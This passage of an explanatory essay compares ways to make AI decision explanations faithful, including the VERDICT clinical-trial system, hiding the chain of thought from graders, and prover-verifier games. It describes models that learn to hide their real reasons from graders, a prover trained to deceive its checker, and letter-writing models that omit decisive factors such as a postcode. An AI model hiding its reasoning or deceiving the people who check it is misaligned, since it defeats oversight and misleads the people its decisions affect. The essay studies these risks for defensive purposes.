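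4. **Find what would change the decision.** A second solver finds the smallest set of facts that would have to be different.
5. **Write it up.** The language model puts the decision, the evidence, the assumptions and the decisive conditions into prose.

VERDICT, using GPT-4.1, was right on 90.2% of 552 patient-trial pairs, compared with 87.9% for the best method that relied on the language model alone. It also led on a second set of 363 pairs, so using explicit rules did not reduce accuracy in these tests. A clinician also compared VERDICT's explanations with those of two other systems, using 16 cases for each. Against the first system, the clinician preferred VERDICT's explanations in 13 cases and the other system's in none, with three ties. Against the second, the clinician preferred VERDICT's in 11 cases and the other system's in three, with two ties.

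The researchers also tested whether language models that made the decisions themselves would stick to the reasons they gave. They took patients whom a model had judged ineligible, rewrote each record so that the stated obstacles no longer applied, and asked the model again. It changed its decision in only 27% to 65% of cases, depending on the method. Even when the model had been explicitly asked to list what would have to change, it changed its decision in only 58% of cases.

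The models are probably somewhat better than these figures suggest. A clinician who checked a sample of the rewritten records judged about 80% of them valid, so some patients may still have been ineligible for good reasons. Even so, a patient who acted on such an explanation could easily find that the answer was still no.

The language models also handled missing information inconsistently. Records are often incomplete, and a policy might tell the system to treat an unmentioned illness as absent. Even when the researchers worked through the policy for the models condition by condition, they reached the required decision in only 71% to 81% of cases, whereas a solver applies the same policy every time.

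### Where the guarantee stops

Changing the decisive conditions in VERDICT's formal version of a case is mathematically guaranteed to change the decision. The guarantee covers only the formal version, and the language model can still make mistakes when it reads the criteria and the record.

On the second set of cases, VERDICT disagreed with the official judgement 59 times. Errors in translating the criteria caused 10 of these disagreements, and 31 arose because the system filled in missing information differently from the people who made the judgements. The records were also artificial, and real hospital notes are longer, messier and more contradictory.

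For example, if the language model overlooks the deeds to a loan applicant's house, the solver will refuse her for a reason that is factually wrong but did determine the decision. She can at least contest that reason.

The other, worse possibility is that her postcode sways how the language model reads her file. Suppose the rules require a stable income, and the model has to decide whether her freelance work counts. If her postcode leads it to decide against her, the solver receives only the conclusion "no stable income", and the certificate will be valid but will omit the postcode. The clerk does the same thing when he rejects an applicant for one reason and forwards only the page that supports another. To catch this, the bank would have to change the postcode, run the language model again and check whether its judgement changes.

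The language model that writes VERDICT's final explanation could also introduce errors by softening a condition or leaving out an assumption. Khan requires that any software rewording a certificate add no claims to it, but someone has to enforce this. A person can fairly easily check a paragraph against a short certificate, but checking it against 400 factors is harder.

The smallest change may not be useful either. VERDICT weights every fact equally when it searches, so its explanation could be that a patient would qualify if she were ten years younger. Khan's method assigns a weight to each change and considers only those an operator can make. A bank would need to do the same, and decide how to compare finding a guarantor with paying off a credit card.

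### Keeping approval away from the reasoning

Most language models make decisions that no solver could derive. Developers can at least avoid teaching these models to hide their reasons, which the models can learn to do when people or reward models grade their chain of thought.

The simplest precaution is to show graders only the final answer. Training then doesn't reward the model for making its chain of thought look innocent, and the developer can still read the chain of thought to find problems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model that states in its chain of thought that it intends to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves this out. OpenAI checks how well monitors can detect such behaviour both during training and before release.

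This removes one incentive to hide reasons but does not make the chain of thought faithful. The model can use a detail such as a postcode without mentioning it, and nothing rewards the model for mentioning it. Training on the final answer may also affect the reasoning indirectly, because the same network writes both. Without a reward for readability, the chain of thought may be tiring or hard to follow, as people found with DeepSeek R1's.

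Users therefore need a separate explanation, as Bhambri and colleagues recommended. A bank could have one model decide and a second turn its reasoning into a letter. It could then train the second model on what applicants find clear, without changing the first. But this training may also reward the second model for pleasing applicants, so it may learn to leave out postcodes even when the first model used them.

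The bank would need to compare each letter with the reasoning behind it and reject letters that omit a decisive point. This is easier than judging whether a reason is real, because the checker has both texts. Young's results suggest that the check would often find omissions, since the models mentioned cues about three times as often in their chains of thought as in their final answers. It would not help when the chain of thought also omits the cue.

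### Training for answers that people can check

Another form of training rewards a model for answers that are easy to check. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Yining Chen and colleagues at OpenAI used a prover-verifier game to do this for school maths problems. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, learns to judge whether they are correct. The prover is rewarded in some rounds for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in others for wrong ones that it accepts. The verifier then learns from the wrong solutions it accepted.

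The idea is that a solution clear enough for a small model should also be clear enough for a person in a hurry. As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the honest prover's solutions but worse at spotting errors in the deceptive prover's. The method therefore also produces, as a by-product, a model that is good at deceiving people.

A prover trained only to get the right answer solved more problems than one also trained for clarity, but its solutions were harder for people to check. A developer who wants checkable answers may therefore have to accept more wrong ones.

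Another difference from the other methods is that the game rewards a proof for being valid and easy to follow, even if the model found the answer in some other way. This hardly matters for a maths problem, but someone who is refused a loan wants the bank's real reason.

### Comparing the approaches

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness to the reader as separate goals, and argues that no single kind of explanation or measure is enough for every purpose. The methods in this section also differ in the goals they serve.

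| Approach | Soundness | Comprehensibility | Range of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarding faithfulness | Improves for the influences tested, with no guarantee for others | Ordinary words, but the studies did not test people's understanding | Any decision whose input someone can alter and run again |
| Deriving decisions from rules | Guaranteed within the formal version of the case | A few conditions, clear to anyone who knows the terms | Decisions for which someone can write the rules |
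| Keeping graders away from the reasoning | Removes a reason to hide influences | The reasoning may be hard to read, so users need a separate account | Any model that reasons in text |
| Prover-verifier games | Not rewarded | Easier for people to check | Tasks where developers know the right answers |

A bank with a simple scorecard should use the second approach. It could calculate exactly which improvements would get each applicant a loan, so it would not need a language model to guess them. It could still use a language model to read documents and write letters, and test how well it does both.

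The choice is harder for a bank whose neural network predicts repayment better than any scorecard. VERDICT's accuracy is encouraging, but doctors had already written the entry criteria for its trials, whereas nobody has written down what makes a person repay a loan. The bank could fit a set of rules to the network's decisions, but the rules would approximate the network, as LIME does, and they would give the real reason for a decision only if the bank used them to make it.

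If the lender keeps the network, it has to rely on tests. It can change an applicant's postcode, collateral and debts, record which changes alter the decision, and reward a model for writing letters that agree with the results. It can only test influences that someone thinks of, so it should also let applicants suggest some.
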